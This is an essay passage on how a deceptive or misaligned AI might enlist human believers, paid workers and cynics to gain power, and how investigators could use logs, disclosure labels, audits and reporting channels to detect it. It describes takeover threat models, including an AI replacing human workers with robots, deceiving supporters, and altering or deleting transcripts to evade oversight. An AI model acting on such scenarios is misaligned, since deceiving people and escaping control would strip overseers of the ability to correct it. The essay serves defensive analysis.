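The most thorough account of how AI could make human allies unnecessary is about human leaders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines how a head of state, a military officer or the chief executive of an AI company might seize power. Even a dictator currently needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do their work while remaining loyal to one person. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even his closest human allies.

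If this is right, believers would lose much of their power to restrain a leader. Soldiers who joined to defend the constitution could object to a coup, but their objections would matter less if robots held the weapons. The authors stress that this depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025 and on governments and armies deploying it, and they do not show that it will happen.

The argument carries over to a misaligned AI only in part. An AI would not have to find loyal machines in quite the way a human ruler would, since it might run many copies of itself, but it would still need access to robots, factories and weapons. People might have to grant that access, and they could notice how the AI used it. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan*, a summary of an interview, suggests how this dependence on people might end. AI systems could first use human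 workers to build robots and then use the robots to replace them.

In the worked model, a principal that could replace its allies would no longer lose future work when one left, but a defector might be able to do damage for longer. A former helper who could no longer slow the factories might still tell a government where they were, which would matter for as long as the government could act on it. An AI would therefore need more than replacement workers before it could safely ignore the people it had betrayed.

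Forethought also describes a coup in which a human leader uses AI systems that he believes are loyal to him, succeeds for a time, and then loses power to them. He may have been entirely cynical about the public cause and still have trusted the AI systems. A collaborator who knows that a cause is a pretext can still be wrong about whose interests it serves.

### Believers, paid workers and cynics

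No one has observed these kinds of helper working for a deceptive AI, so the comparison below is an inference from the human cases.

| | Believers | Paid workers | Cynics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Strong with people who know and trust them | Usually weak beyond the task itself | Can be strong while their motive stays hidden |
| Knowledge | Often little about the AI's aims | Often one task and one contact | Enough to see that the cause is a pretext |
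| Reliability | Good until the AI acts against what they are loyal to | Depends on pay, care and the risk of arrest | Good until someone offers them more |
| Evidence left behind | Public statements and long conversations | Payments, job listings and messages | Compromising messages, which they may try to destroy |

Even an AI that argues well in writing might want human believers, because they have reputations and can do things it cannot, such as vote or speak at a town meeting.

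Paid workers would know little about an AI's aims, but they could give useful evidence of what it did. A payment record and a delivery address could connect jobs that seemed harmless separately.

Cynics are the hardest to approach, because someone has to tell them enough to make the bargain. Bengio and colleagues point out that trying to persuade a person risks leaking part of the plan. A cynic who turns down the offer can report what he heard, and one who accepts can later sell what he knows.

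Written records could make all three more useful to investigators than the human agents of the 1930s were. Anthony Blunt could deny what Goronwy Rees remembered of an old conversation, but conversations with an AI usually produce a transcript. The transcript helps only if someone keeps it, and an AI that controlled its own computers might be able to alter or delete it.

### Practical safeguards

Private messages can differ between supporters, so investigators would need copies of what a system told people. Companies could let users keep complete copies of their own conversations, and could preserve logs when someone reports serious manipulation. An independent body should be able to check that nobody has altered these records, since the company might be embarrassed by their contents and the AI might have access to the files. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so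 a permanent archive of every conversation would threaten their privacy and be useful to a blackmailer. Deleting logs quickly by default, and keeping them longer only for specific investigations, would reduce that danger but lose some evidence.

People should also know when they are dealing with an AI, though a label is unlikely to make them much harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* that policy messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, with no significant difference between messages labeled as AI-written, labeled as human-written or left unlabeled.

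*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether it helps to disclose a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that its content is AI-generated. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that goal. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a prominent label, before and during the conversation, identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal.

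| Disclosure | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and persuasive instructions | 6.3 |

The label added little because 98 or 99 percent of participants in every group already realized they were talking to a chatbot. Those who saw the instructions argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. The experiment cannot show which part of the disclosure worked. The researchers had also chosen policies on which chatbots were known to be persuasive.

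This kind of disclosure would be very useful against a human principal hiding behind a chatbot, but much less useful against a misaligned AI, whose real aim would not appear in its instructions and might be unknown to the company running it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because an operator could lie about its purpose. For a misaligned AI, auditors would have to examine the system itself. Forethought recommends auditing a model, its training data and its training code for secret loyalties to a person. Similar audits might reveal an AI's own hidden aims, but no one can yet guarantee that they would.

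Labels are still useful when people can't tell on their own that they are dealing with an AI. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. A worker who knows that an AI gave him a task can tell investigators later, which the TaskRabbit worker who helped GPT-4 could not have done.

Former helpers also need a safe way to come forward. Some ex-Communists kept quiet because they feared prosecution or wanted to protect their friends. A worker who had unknowingly run an errand for an AI could fear that the police would treat him as its accomplice, while someone who had loved a chatbot might mainly fear ridicule. A reporting service should be independent of the company that made the system and let people describe what they did before giving their names. It could offer legal protection to those who acted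 unwittingly. Immunity for those who helped knowingly is a harder question, because promising it may be the only way to learn what they know, but it also gives them a reason to invent things. Investigators should check their stories against records and avoid the American government's mistake of paying Harvey Matusow for accusations.

A loss of believers is an unreliable sign of deception. A deceptive AI might have no believers to lose, keep them by never changing its public cause, or have supporters who stay whatever it does. People also leave chatbots for ordinary reasons such as price or a worse update, and a wave of angry departures may only mean that a company has retired a popular model. Investigators should take former supporters seriously when they come forward, but should also examine systems and records on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has complained.
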